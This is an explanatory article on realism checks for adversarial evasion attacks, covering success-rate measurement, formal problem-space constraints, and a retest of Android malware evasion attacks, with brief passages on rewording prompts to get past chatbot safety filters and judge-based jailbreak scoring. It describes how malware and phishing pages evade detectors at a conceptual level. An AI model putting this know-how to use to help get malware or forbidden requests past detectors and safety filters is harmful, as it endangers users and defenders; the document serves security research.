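# Realism Checks on Adversarial Inputs: Working Programs, Natural Images and Readable Prompts

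## What makes an altered input realistic

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. In machine learning, developers collect correctly labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write the sorting rules by hand. A malware detector sorts files into harmful and harmless, and an image classifier assigns a photograph to a category such as "stop sign". A safety filter in front of a chatbot lets some prompts (the requests that users type) through and blocks others.

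An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output, without changing the model or its training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early work on these attacks to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004; research on image-recognition neural networks followed in 2013. For example, a malware author may alter a file until it gets past a detector. Someone may put stickers on a stop sign so that it is classified as a different sign by a car's camera system. A chatbot user may reword a forbidden request until it gets through the filter.

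A realism constraint is a condition, besides fooling the model, that an altered input must meet for an attacker to use it in the real world. For example, an altered malware file must still infect a computer, and a reworded request must still obtain the forbidden answer. A realism check tests whether an input meets the constraint.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is a common measure of an attack's strength. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on object recognition in radar images, defines it as the fraction of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong under attack. It leaves out inputs that the model misjudged from the start, since these need no attack. If a detector catches 100 of 120 malicious files, and an attacker alters those 100 so that 80 of them evade detection, the attack success rate is 80 per cent.

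This is a raw attack success rate, because it counts every file that fools the detector, working or not. If only 20 of the 80 still run and do their damage, the valid attack success rate is much lower:

- raw rate = inputs that fool the model ÷ inputs attacked = 80 ÷ 100 = 80 per cent
- valid rate = inputs that fool the model and pass the realism checks ÷ inputs attacked = 20 ÷ 100 = 20 per cent

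Some authors instead give the share of successful attacks that are valid, here 20 of 80, or 25 per cent, which readers can easily confuse with the valid rate. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), for example, estimates that 96 to 99 per cent of successful word-swap attacks were not valid. A valid attack could contain only swaps that human raters scored above a set threshold. The figure is an estimate because the raters judged single swaps and the paper combined their scores by probability.

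Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed patterns on vehicle roofs that are meant to mislead models analysing aerial pictures. Covering part of a vehicle makes it harder to find whatever the pattern, so a raw success rate can overstate the pattern's effect. They therefore subtracted the success rate of a control of the same size. This removed most of the apparent success against object detectors, and the net rate never exceeded 2.6 per cent.

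A successful attack is harder to identify with prompts than with images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a misclassified picture is easy to record, whereas a chatbot's reply has no correct label, so someone must decide whether it is harmful. Researchers usually leave that decision to another language model, the judge, and many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. If only half of them are, a reported rate of 90 per cent falls to 45 per cent. In one comparison, the correction moved an attack called BoN from the highest success rate to the lowest. BoN makes many attempts at each request, which gives the judge many chances to err.

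### Doing the job and escaping notice

A realism check asks one of two questions: does the altered input still do its job, or would anyone notice the change?

A program's functionality is what it does when run, and an altered program that crashes on launch has lost it. For pictures and texts, the counterpart is label validity, which means that people still give the altered input its original label. A stop sign with stickers keeps its label as long as drivers read it as a stop sign. An attack can destroy label validity and still appear to succeed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes pictures, altered within a fixed pixel limit, that clearly look like the wrong class to people as well as to the model, so the model's answer is hardly a mistake.

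An altered input is imperceptible if people cannot tell it from an unaltered one. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, measures this by comparing their ratings of altered and unaltered images. An input is natural if, seen on its own, it looks or reads like a genuine one. For texts, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) defines naturalness by whether readers think a person wrote them. In its example of a failure, an attack got a fake news item past a detector by rewording it, but the new version mentioned a "Donald Hobo", and few readers would take it for news.

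An altered input can have some of these properties and lack others. A malicious file with one wrong byte looks like any other in its folder but may not start. Malware padded with pointless code can run perfectly well and still look odd to an analyst at first glance. A film review altered so that its praise becomes criticism can read naturally, but it no longer has its original label. A photograph of a different cat is natural and keeps the label "cat", but anyone who compares it with the original can see that it is a different picture. A prompt with gibberish at the end may draw out a forbidden answer, though no one would mistake it for an ordinary request. If the same prompt is reworded too mildly, it reads well but doesn't produce a useful answer.

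### Five rules for attackers

The attacker's situation determines which of these properties an altered input must have. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) proposed five sets of rules, which differ in whether the attacker may choose the starting input and in what conditions the altered input must meet.

| Rule | Starting input | What the altered input must satisfy | Example |
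|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Given | No person can tell it from the original | A photograph with pixel changes too faint to see |
| Content-preserving | Given | The content survives, though the change may be obvious | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | Free choice | It seems genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
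| Content-constrained | Free choice | It carries a certain kind of content or payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still works |
| Unconstrained | Free choice | Nothing beyond fooling the model | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An altered input can preserve its content even when the changes are easy to see. Someone pirating a boxing match has to get that particular broadcast past a system that compares streams with copyrighted material. The viewers have not paid and want to see the fight, so they will put up with odd cropping or a wide border around the picture, and are in effect on the attacker's side. In other cases, such as when someone posts a compromising picture to harass a person, the viewers are neutral, but the attacker still needs the person to be recognisable.

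The attacker's opponent can also be a human, whose presence determines how realistic the input must be. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that bars a group of people from an area where guards also patrol. The group can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the attack is unconstrained.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker had to obey the indistinguishable rule, which allows only changes people cannot see, and found none. A less visible change often helps, since the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input. For example, knocking over a stop sign is easier than making the subtle alterations researchers had often imagined would mislead self-driving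 cars, and it takes no knowledge of machine learning. The finding was relevant in 2018 because well over fifty papers on defences had adopted rules that, within Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, were closest to the indistinguishable rule.

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *AdVersarial*, offering as a counterexample ad-blocking software that recognises online advertisements by sight and hides them. They argued that an advertising network has to get specific advertisements past the blocker, so it cannot keep trying new ones until one gets through, and that the user should not notice the attack. Both points are fair, but the user never sees the unaltered advertisement and so cannot compare the two. This suggests that an altered advertisement would serve the network just as well if it looked normal and kept its message intact. The example therefore supports a need for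 stealth more clearly than a need for strict indistinguishability from the original.

Evidence on real attackers tends to support Gilmer and colleagues. NIST describes an analysis of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The analysts found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The analysis covered only one detector, and it would have missed subtler attacks that the detector classified confidently.

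Prompts fit the scheme loosely. Researchers keep an altered picture close to its original because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. Rando and colleagues observe that a chatbot should never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. There is therefore no original to stay close to, and most studies allow prompts of any form. Only a filter or a reader then limits what the attacker can write.

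### Who enforces a constraint

A constraint limits a real attacker only if breaking it puts the attacker at a disadvantage. The world itself, an automatic filter, or a human observer may enforce the constraint, or the experimenter may be the only one who does.

An altered program that crashes is useless to the attacker, even if it fools the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues included such requirements in a 2020 model with four formal constraints. Printed objects have similar limits, since a printer cannot reproduce every colour, a roof panel has edges, and a camera at altitude loses fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colour patches to find which colours one printer could reproduce, then searched for patterns within that range. The restriction did not consistently weaken the attack. Compared with patterns drawn from a uniform set of digital colours, net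 success rose on three of six models that outline objects from a fixed list of categories, and fell on two of four object detectors. A trial with printed decals detected no effect, but it could rule out only rates above 13.3 per cent, so it could not exclude the simulated rate of 12.1 per cent.

An automatic filter enforces realism less absolutely. It might reject prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. An attacker then has to keep perplexity low, however the prompt looks to a person. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, treat escaping automatic detection and escaping human inspection as separate properties of an altered image. They add a third, surviving compression, which belongs with the limits that the world imposes.

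Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, bring filters and people under one definition. Either is a "distinguisher", a function D that outputs 1 for an input it takes to be an attack and 0 for one it takes to be genuine. The measure of stealth is the gap between two probabilities:

|P(D = 1 for altered inputs) − P(D = 1 for genuine inputs)|

A gap of zero means the distinguisher cannot tell the two groups apart. On this view, pixel distance and image-quality scores are substitutes for using people as the distinguisher.

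In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether phishing pages that evade a detector also deceive people. A phishing page has to do both, but the second step had received little study. They showed 470 people screenshots that included legitimate pages. Half the participants also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Participants recognised 51 per cent of the ordinary phishing pages and 62 per cent of the evasive ones. The second group also mistook about 12 per cent of legitimate pages for phishing, so the gap in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's sense was roughly 50 percentage points. For a phisher, though, the ordinary phishing page is the more useful comparison, and how much more often people caught the evasive pages depended heavily on the kind of change. People caught 85 per cent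 of pages with added typos. For each of three other kinds of change, including a new background image, they caught only 50 to 56 per cent, about the same as for unaltered phishing pages. Real evasive pages, collected after they had passed a commercial detector, fell in between at 63 per cent.

A raw success rate would count all of these evasive pages as successes, but the pages with typos deceived people in only 15 per cent of cases. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so ordinary users would probably catch fewer pages of every kind.

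Some constraints apply only in experiments, and the usual example is a limit on how far each pixel may change. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to attacks within such a limit as necessary but not sufficient for a robust model, and they value the limit because it lets researchers compare methods quantitatively. Gilmer and colleagues are more critical of a similar limit in malware research, where some papers on defences let the attacker change only a few of the features, the numbers that a detector computes from a file. Malware writers have no reason to stay within that limit, because they can rewrite code in many ways that leave it working, and exceeding the limit doesn't make a file any less able to infect a computer.

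## The 2020 model of attacks on real objects, and why constraints limit success

When a malware writer edits a program, the features that a detector computes from it change. Early research on evasion attacks often edited the features directly, which is easier but leaves open whether any working program has the edited features. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) built a formal model of this gap between features and real objects. The paper appeared at a security conference in 2020, and its model covers pictures, sound and text as well as programs. Of more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning from the preceding six years, they counted roughly 40 on malware, and many of those edited only the features.

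### From a program to its features and back

The problem space contains real objects, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that a model works with. A feature mapping φ converts an object z to its list x, so φ(z) = x. DREBIN, the Android malware detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, represents an app by its components, such as permissions and web addresses, with a 1 for each component present and a 0 for each one absent. It adds up the learned weights of the components present and classifies the app as malware if the total is above zero.

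Computing an app's features is straightforward, but an attacker has to work in reverse. After working out which list of numbers would fool the detector, the attacker must find an app that has it, and there is usually no procedure for doing so. Many different apps can have the same list because the detector ignores most of what an app contains. Other lists match no possible app, such as one that records five named imported functions but a total of three imports.

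Pictures are easier to attack than programs, although a neural network's internal features do not determine the picture either. The mapping from pixels to features is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the model's score and change the pixels accordingly. An attacker cannot do this calculation for a program, and has to try edits and observe their effect or rely on an approximate reverse mapping. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes the resulting split in research, with attacks on images generally working in feature space and attacks on malware generally working on the executable files.

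### The four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to state four constraints when they design an attack. An altered object is valid if it meets all four.

| Constraint | What it requires | Example for programs | Example for pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the change automatically | Adding code without removing any | Pixel values stay whole numbers from 0 to 255 |
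| Preserved semantics | The object keeps its function or meaning | The same output for the same input | The picture does not turn into another class |
| Plausibility | The object seems genuine to a person who inspects it | Source code looks hand-written | A printed pattern on glasses passes for a design |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives automatic cleaning before the model sees it | Removal of code that never runs | Compression |

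These four terms remain standard in work on Android malware. *REPLICANT* (2026) and *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) both use all of them. Cavallaro also co-authored the original model.

Ideally a researcher would meet the second constraint by proving that the altered program always behaves like the original, but program equivalence is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of programs. For example, one program might print "done" at once, while another first runs some code that prints nothing and then prints "done". The two behave alike only if that code eventually finishes. An algorithm that could compare any two programs could therefore also tell whether any piece of code ever finishes, which no algorithm can do.

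Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preserved semantics by a set of tests. Two programs are equivalent relative to that set if they give the same result on every test. Equivalence can still be proved in some cases. For example, code that never runs cannot change what the rest of the program does, and their own attack relied on this. But where the evidence consists of tests, it can miss any difference the tests don't check. If the only test is whether the app installs, an app that installs and then does nothing counts as equivalent to the original.

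Plausibility also has to be tested, usually by people. In earlier attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues reviewed, researchers surveyed developers about altered source code and ran a user study on altered text.

The formal condition for preprocessing is that it leaves the altered object unchanged. This is stricter than an attacker needs. Compression slightly changes nearly every picture, but the attack still works if the model misclassifies the compressed version. Requiring only that the model still err after preprocessing would fit the attacker's aim better.

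### Side-effect features

Building a change into a working object often adds features that the attacker did not want. Suppose a detector gives a program a score of +1.5 and flags anything above 0. The attacker finds two harmless-looking features worth −1.0 and −0.8, which would lower the score to −0.3. But the code that carries them needs a permission to work, and the detector counts that permission as a sign of malware, worth +0.5. This raises the score to +0.2, so the detector still flags the program.

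| Stage | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | | +1.5 | Caught |
| Planned features only | 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 | −0.3 | Evades |
| Working program | −0.3 + 0.5 | +0.2 | Caught |

The permission is a side-effect feature. In the model's notation, the attacker plans a change δ to the features x, but the finished program has the features x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. An attack that works on features alone would count as a success here, even though the finished program is caught.

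Side effects can also help the attacker. If the permission had been worth −0.2, the program would have scored −0.5 and evaded detection by a wider margin than planned. The attacker can offset a harmful side effect by adding another feature worth −0.4, which brings the score from +0.2 to −0.2 if this addition has no side effects of its own. But the attacker generally cannot calculate η in advance, because the same code can have different side effects in two programs, depending on what each already contains.

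The size of the side effects depends on the kind of change and the kind of object. Pierazzi and colleagues put them at zero for the attacks on images, audio and text that they reviewed, and for an attack on Windows programs that only appended bytes to the end of the file. Attacks that moved whole pieces of code from one program into another did have side effects.

### When an attack exists

Two theorems relate attacks on features to attacks on real objects. The first is that a valid altered program can evade the detector only if some permitted change to the original program's features evades it.

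The paper proves this by contradiction, but a direct argument also works. When an edited program is valid and evades the detector, its edits add up to a total change in its features, side effects included. That change also evades the detector, because the detector uses only the features. The change is permitted too, because the rules for the feature space exclude only what no valid program could have. A researcher can therefore search the feature space first, with little effort. If no permitted change there evades the detector, no edited program can.

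By the second theorem, an attack on the real object is certain to exist if some change to the features evades the detector and the attacker can make every permitted change exactly, in a valid object and without side effects. In the proof, the attacker lists the features that have to change and alters them one at a time, using edits that each affect only one feature. The finished object has exactly the planned features, so the detector misjudges it.

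Digital pictures come close to meeting this condition when the features are pixels. An attacker can set any pixel without changing its neighbours, and the resulting list of numbers is itself a picture. The match is imperfect because an attack may produce fractional values, while a picture file stores whole numbers, so rounding can undo a very small change. Compressing the picture before it reaches the model can do the same.

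The sufficient condition requires full control over every feature, which is far more than an attacker needs. One feature list that evades the detector is enough if it belongs to a working program. Rullo (2026) gives the exact requirement in *Phantomware*, a study of how to train detectors on new malware families. An attack exists if and only if the detector takes at least one working version of the malicious program for harmless.

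The set may be empty, and then no attack can succeed. Rullo points out that even when it isn't empty, no fixed number of search steps is enough for every program, detector and attack. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a program has no version that evades detection.

### Why constraints lower the ceiling

The central argument about realism relies almost entirely on the fact that the best option in a set cannot be better than the best option in a larger set that includes all the same options. The argument for a single program and a single detector is as follows.

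1. Let F be the set of feature lists that an attack may propose when it works on numbers alone. Let R be the set of lists that belong to valid altered programs. Every list in R is also in F.
2. The attacker wants the lowest score. Whichever list has the lowest score in R is available in F too, so the lowest score in F is at least as low.
3. If even the lowest score in F is above 0, every score in R is above 0 as well, and the program has no valid version that evades.
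4. Over many programs, each one with an evading version in R also has an evading list in F. The share that a perfect attack can get past the detector under the constraints is therefore no higher than the share without them.

Suppose F contains lists with scores of −2.0, −0.9, −0.3 and +0.4. If working programs exist only for the last two, the best available score rises from −2.0 to −0.3, and the attack still succeeds, but by a smaller margin. If a working program exists only for the last one, the attack fails. Pierazzi and colleagues make the same point about an attack's confidence, meaning how far past the detector's threshold it gets. The most confident attack on real objects can be no more confident than the most confident attack on features. Herzog and colleagues therefore call an attack on features a "theoretical upper-bound".

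The first step can fail if a researcher limits feature changes in a way that real attackers need not follow. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android malware for changing at most 20 features. Evading Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, requires changing more than 50 features on average. A researcher who tests with the 20-feature limit could therefore conclude that Sec-SVM resists attack, although working apps that evade it exist. R is then not contained in F, so the result for F is not an upper bound on what a malware writer can do.

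The argument also doesn't show how much constraints lower the limit on an attack's success, or whether they lower it at all. Evidence from network security is mixed. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) studied records of network traffic and phishing pages. Such records follow rules. For example, certain markers can occur only in connections that use the protocol TCP. The researchers had an algorithm learn the rules from data by starting with every possible rule and deleting each one that a real record broke. They chose the most permissive set of rules this could yield, to avoid understating the attacker's strength. Up to 82 per cent of the inputs produced by standard attacks broke the rules, and enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy under attack by up to 34 per cent.

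*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) had also expected constrained systems to resist attack better, but found that the constraints gave little protection. Attacks designed to obey the rules succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, and about half the time when they could change only five randomly chosen features. The two findings are compatible, because an attack that ignores the rules may break them most of the time even when enough permissible inputs exist for an attack that follows them.

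Herzog and colleagues describe a case in which a constraint makes evasion impossible. They allowed attackers to add code to Android malware but not to remove or disguise any, and tested monotone detectors, whose score can never fall when an app gains features. Adding code therefore cannot hide malware that such a detector already catches, and none of the five attacks they tried evaded one. Under the same constraint, the strongest attack succeeded at least 95.7 per cent of the time against all but one of the ordinary detectors from earlier work, and 64.4 per cent of the time against the remaining one.

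They calculated these rates from the recorded effects of each piece of code on the features, without building each app, so the high figures may overstate what working apps would achieve. This does not affect the zero, which follows from the detector's design whatever features an addition brings. However, the new monotone detector scored lower on F1, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, with 38.4 per cent against 48.1 per cent for the same design without the restriction. The protection also depends on attackers being limited to additions, so it does not cover an attacker who can remove the signs of malware and keep the malware working.

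### What measured rates can miss

The argument that constraints limit success applies to perfect attacks, but experiments measure the attacks that researchers ran. A better search under strict constraints can succeed more often than a worse one without constraints. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence appears to do better against an attacker with more freedom. The freer attacker could always imitate the restricted one, so such a result points to a flaw in the search.

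In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) attacked neural networks that judged loan applications and network traffic. Each kind of record had rules to follow. In a loan application, for example, the monthly instalment has to follow from the amount, the interest rate and the length of the loan. A standard attack that ignored the rules fooled the loan model 22.2 per cent of the time. Another method, which included following the rules among its goals from the start, fooled the model 97.5 per cent of the time with applications that followed them.

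The results on network traffic show how much depends on when an experiment applies a constraint:

| Method | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, no attention to rules | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Standard attack, then repair of broken rules | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Search with the rules inside it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Filtering afterwards would have discarded every result of the standard attack, and a researcher might have concluded that the rules made the model safe. Repairing the results also failed, because the repaired records no longer fooled the model. Yet a search that kept to the rules throughout succeeded on all 389 malicious records. Filtering afterwards measures how often an attack that ignores the rules happens to produce a usable record, so a rate of zero is little evidence of safety against an attacker who knows them. The 100 per cent success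 rate is also limited, because the rules concern features. Every real record obeys them, but a list of numbers that does so may still not correspond to any real traffic.

Weak checks, by contrast, can make the reported success rate too high, because each test that a researcher leaves out lets more broken objects count as successes. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their altered apps on a simulated phone. They called this a smoke test, meaning a quick check for gross damage. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) retested the attack and found that many of its apps did not keep their original behaviour.

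Pierazzi and colleagues reported 100 per cent evasion, but only among apps that their tool could build without an error. Those apps made up between 73.3 and 89.5 per cent of the malware they attacked, depending on the detector and on how confident an attack they wanted. They left out the failures because bugs in the tool set no theoretical limit on the attack. That is reasonable for estimating what a better-equipped attacker could do, but the success rate of an attacker with the same tool is at most the share of apps that it builds.

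Some studies report how many altered inputs fool the model and how many pass the realism checks, but not how many do both. The two figures still confine the valid attack success rate to a range. If a is the share that evades and b is the share that passes, both counted over the same altered inputs, then:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ valid rate ≤ min(a, b)

The valid rate is the share of inputs that both evade and pass. It cannot exceed the share that evade or the share that pass, because every valid input belongs to both groups. The two groups together cannot contain more than all the inputs, so if their shares add up to more than 100 per cent, at least the excess must be overlap. If 80 per cent evade and 50 per cent pass, the shares add up to 130 per cent, so the valid rate lies between 30 and 50 per cent. If 60 per cent evade and 30 per cent pass, it lies between 0 and 30 per cent.

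Multiplying the two shares gives the valid rate, 40 per cent in the first example, only if evading and passing are unrelated. They will often be related, because a larger change tends to evade the model more easily but also to break more programs. That would make the valid rate lower than the product.

The lower limit also requires that both shares count the same altered version of each input. In one of Simonetto and colleagues' tests, on features of Windows malware, the attack found versions that obeyed the rules for 100 per cent of the originals and versions that evaded the model for 100 per cent, which would give a lower limit of 100 per cent. But the attack found versions that did both for only 39.3 per cent. This is probably because the search produced many candidates for each original, and one could obey the rules while another fooled the model. The upper limit still holds, since a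 candidate that does both also counts towards each separate share.

### The dispute over plausibility and preprocessing

Scano and colleagues accept that an attack must use feasible changes and preserve what the app does, but in an appendix to *DroidBreaker* they argue that the model's other two constraints should not be strict requirements.

Earlier papers dismissed some changes because a simple preprocessing step would remove them. Scano and colleagues say that no machine-learning malware detector has such a step, so the changes still work. The step would have to find code that never runs, which is difficult and error-prone, and deleting the wrong code would damage legitimate apps.

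On plausibility, they object that an attacker may need only to get past a detector, which is a different goal from deceiving an analyst. They also point out that nobody had tested whether the altered Android apps look genuine. Pierazzi and colleagues had inferred that they do because the method takes code from real apps. But the method also disguises the inserted code by hiding it behind conditions that are hard to analyse, and Pierazzi and colleagues had counted disguised code as suspicious. They supported their inference with what they called a qualitative comparison of summary statistics, in which the vast majority of altered apps fell within the range of 99.7 per cent of harmless ones. They had used no human distinguisher, in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms.

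Scano and colleagues support their view by citing Gilmer and colleagues, who could not find an attacker that needs imperceptible changes. But plausibility corresponds to a different rule, the non-suspicious one, for which Gilmer and colleagues thought good examples might exist. Their scheme still supports Scano and colleagues, because it places malware under the content-constrained rule, which requires only a working payload.

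The best reply is that both constraints affect how long an attack keeps working. Pierazzi and colleagues had in mind a service that alters malware in bulk. Antivirus companies often flag programs for being disguised, so a conspicuous method used thousands of times is likely to prompt a countermeasure. The researchers also observe that fragile features are usually the first to change when developers improve a model. An attack that depends on a missing cleaning step may stop working once a defender adds that step.

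The formal model can accommodate both positions because the researcher chooses the tests. A researcher who expects no analyst and no cleaning step can leave those two sets of tests empty, so that every altered app passes them. Three of the eleven attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compared had no stated requirement on preprocessing. Scano and colleagues are therefore right that an app can evade a detector without looking plausible, and a researcher studying only automatic detection has no reason to discard it. The stricter tests are needed to support a claim that malware would also escape an analyst or still evade the detector after an update. By the earlier argument about ceilings, removing the two constraints can only raise the best achievable success rate or leave it unchanged, so the rate for a perfect attack without them is an upper limit for settings with an analyst or a cleaning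 step.

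## Android apps that install but no longer behave as before

Researchers who alter Android malware to get it past a detector have usually checked the result by installing and starting the app, often by eye and on a small sample. In June 2026, Scano and colleagues reviewed ten such attacks and found that none of the developers had compared an app's recorded behaviour before and after the change or published their test code. The team retested three of the attacks with a stricter procedure, alongside its own new attack, DroidBreaker.

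Pierazzi and colleagues published one of the three attacks with their formal model in 2020. It copies code from harmless apps into malware. ADE, from the same year, adds or disguises single components of an app. *Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvDroidZero, which needs no knowledge of how the detector works. It adds something to the malware, submits the result to the detector as a query, and uses the returned score to choose the next addition.

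### Install test, crash test and call comparison

The procedure has three stages, each harder to pass than the one before:

1. Install test: the altered app can be rebuilt and signed, and a phone accepts it.
2. Crash test: the app starts, a program taps through its screens, and Android's log shows no fatal error.
3. Call comparison: every monitored call that the original app made to Android also appears when the altered app runs.

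Malware often works in the background without showing anything on the screen or writing to the log, so an app can open normally and respond to every tap even after it has stopped stealing data. To detect this, the researchers recorded calls to Android's programming interface, the functions an app uses to ask the system to store data, open a network connection or contact another app. They monitored the same functions in both versions, and only those that matter for security or help describe what an app does.

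For each attack, the researchers put 100 altered apps through the install test. The later stages take longer, so they drew 50 apps at random for those and ran the original and altered versions of each for four minutes. They used a physical phone because much modern malware hides its behaviour when it detects a simulated one. The program that tapped through the screens followed a systematic order so that both versions received comparable input. Some earlier studies had used random taps, which can reach different screens in each run.

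To avoid crashes unrelated to the attacks, the researchers excluded packed apps, whose real code stays hidden until they run. The results therefore apply to malware that standard tools can open and rebuild.

Even the call comparison can miss a lot. Malware that waits an hour, or waits for a command from its operator, will show little of its behaviour in four minutes. The comparison also checks only whether each function appears in both runs. An altered app that sends stolen messages to the wrong address would pass, because it still calls the function that sends them.

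The check can also fail a working app because of one missing call, even if that call belonged to an advertisement and the malicious part is intact. Two runs of the same app may also differ by chance, for example because a server responds in only one of them. Scano and colleagues don't report comparing two runs of the same original app, which would have shown how often this happens. However, 46 of the 50 apps in their own attack passed, which suggests that chance differences are not common.

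### Results of the retest

| Attack | Install test | Crash test | Call comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 (38 in the paper's text) |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
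| DroidBreaker, with knowledge of the detector | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker, with queries only | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The figures for AdvDroidZero and query-only DroidBreaker are averages over two malware collections, one from 2018 and one from 2020 to 2022.

The released code for the 2020 attack by Pierazzi and colleagues built only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. The attack places copied code behind a condition that is always false, so that the code never runs, but the insertion tool did not recognise the compiled condition as a place to insert code. After a small correction to the condition, the attack always evaded the detector, and all 100 apps in the install test passed. However, none of the 50 apps chosen for the crash test ran properly, a failure that testing only evasion and installation would have missed.

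The insertion tool had added faulty copies of Android's own program parts, which Android does not load. After the researchers removed these copies, all 50 apps ran without a fatal error. It is unclear how many then passed the call comparison, because the paper's table gives 32 (64 per cent) and its text gives 38 (76 per cent), without explanation.

Both figures are lower than the attack's design would suggest. Pierazzi and colleagues relied on conditions meant to be false to keep the copied code from running, and all 100 million they tried came out false. But the conditions themselves do run, and the insertion tool makes further changes. Scano and colleagues suggest that the added conditions prevent some of the original calls. They give no worked example, however, and chance differences between runs could explain some of the failures.

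Some of the trouble may also come from the age of the software. The 2020 attack worked only with certain versions of several Android tools, and the testers contacted the original team and tried several combinations before settling on one. The original team had run its smoke test on a simulated phone, and a different version of Android may have tolerated faults that the newer phone did not.

ADE produced no usable app from the new samples, so the testers used altered apps that ADE's developers had released. All 100 installed, but this does not show how reliably ADE builds apps, because the release would not include failed builds. Of the 50 apps the testers ran, 30 crashed and another 12 ran but did not make all of the original app's calls. In some cases ADE had renamed a part of the app in one place but not in another, so the app later referred to a name that no longer existed.

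He et al., who developed AdvDroidZero, had tested its effect on behaviour in 20 altered apps. They read the decompiled code and found no link between the inserted and original code. They then ran each app beside its original on a simulated phone, and performance and screens matched in all 20 pairs. In the retest, only 28 of 50 apps passed the call comparison. If the true pass rate were 56 per cent for both groups of apps and both tests, all 20 would pass about once in 100,000 tries, so luck does not explain the difference.

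The test methods probably explain much of the difference between the earlier check and the retest, since someone watching a screen cannot see a background service fail. The apps also differed, because the earlier check used apps from attacks limited to ten queries, while the retest allowed 40, so the retested apps may have carried more additions. Some of the retested apps crashed because the inserted code needed missing components or tried to use components it lacked permission to use.

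### Why some attacks break more apps

Under the same conditions, AdvDroidZero altered far more of each app than DroidBreaker did. It changed an average of 3,817 components per app in the older collection and 9,317 in the newer one, while DroidBreaker changed 337 and 328. AdvDroidZero also made the apps about 12 per cent larger, compared with 0.65 per cent for DroidBreaker.

The amount of change only partly explains the failures, though. Whether each change respects Android's rules seems to matter more. When DroidBreaker had full knowledge of the detector, it changed only 8.6 components on average, and 46 of 50 apps passed. When it could only query the detector, it changed about 40 times as many, and the pass count was again 46 of 50. ADE also makes small, targeted changes, but its apps failed most often.

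DroidBreaker uses part of the realism constraint to limit its search. Before the attack starts, it tries to build the app with the candidate changes and discards those that make the build fail. It runs the crash test and the call comparison only after the attack has finished, to filter the results.

The retest also measured side-effect features. The 2020 attack estimates in advance which features each piece of copied code will bring. The estimates averaged 5.0 changed features per app for evading DREBIN and 13.3 for evading Sec-SVM. The finished apps differed from the originals by an average of 20.7 and 26.6 features, respectively, because the estimates left out whatever the insertion tool added to make the copied code fit. The attack still succeeded, but it changed between two and four times as many features as estimated.

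### How many apps both evade and work

With up to 40 queries, AdvDroidZero got 84 per cent of the malware in the older collection past DREBIN, and DroidBreaker got 94 per cent past. These are raw attack success rates. To estimate the valid rates, Scano and colleagues multiplied each by the share of apps that had passed the call comparison:

- AdvDroidZero: 0.84 × 0.56 = 0.47
- DroidBreaker: 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.86

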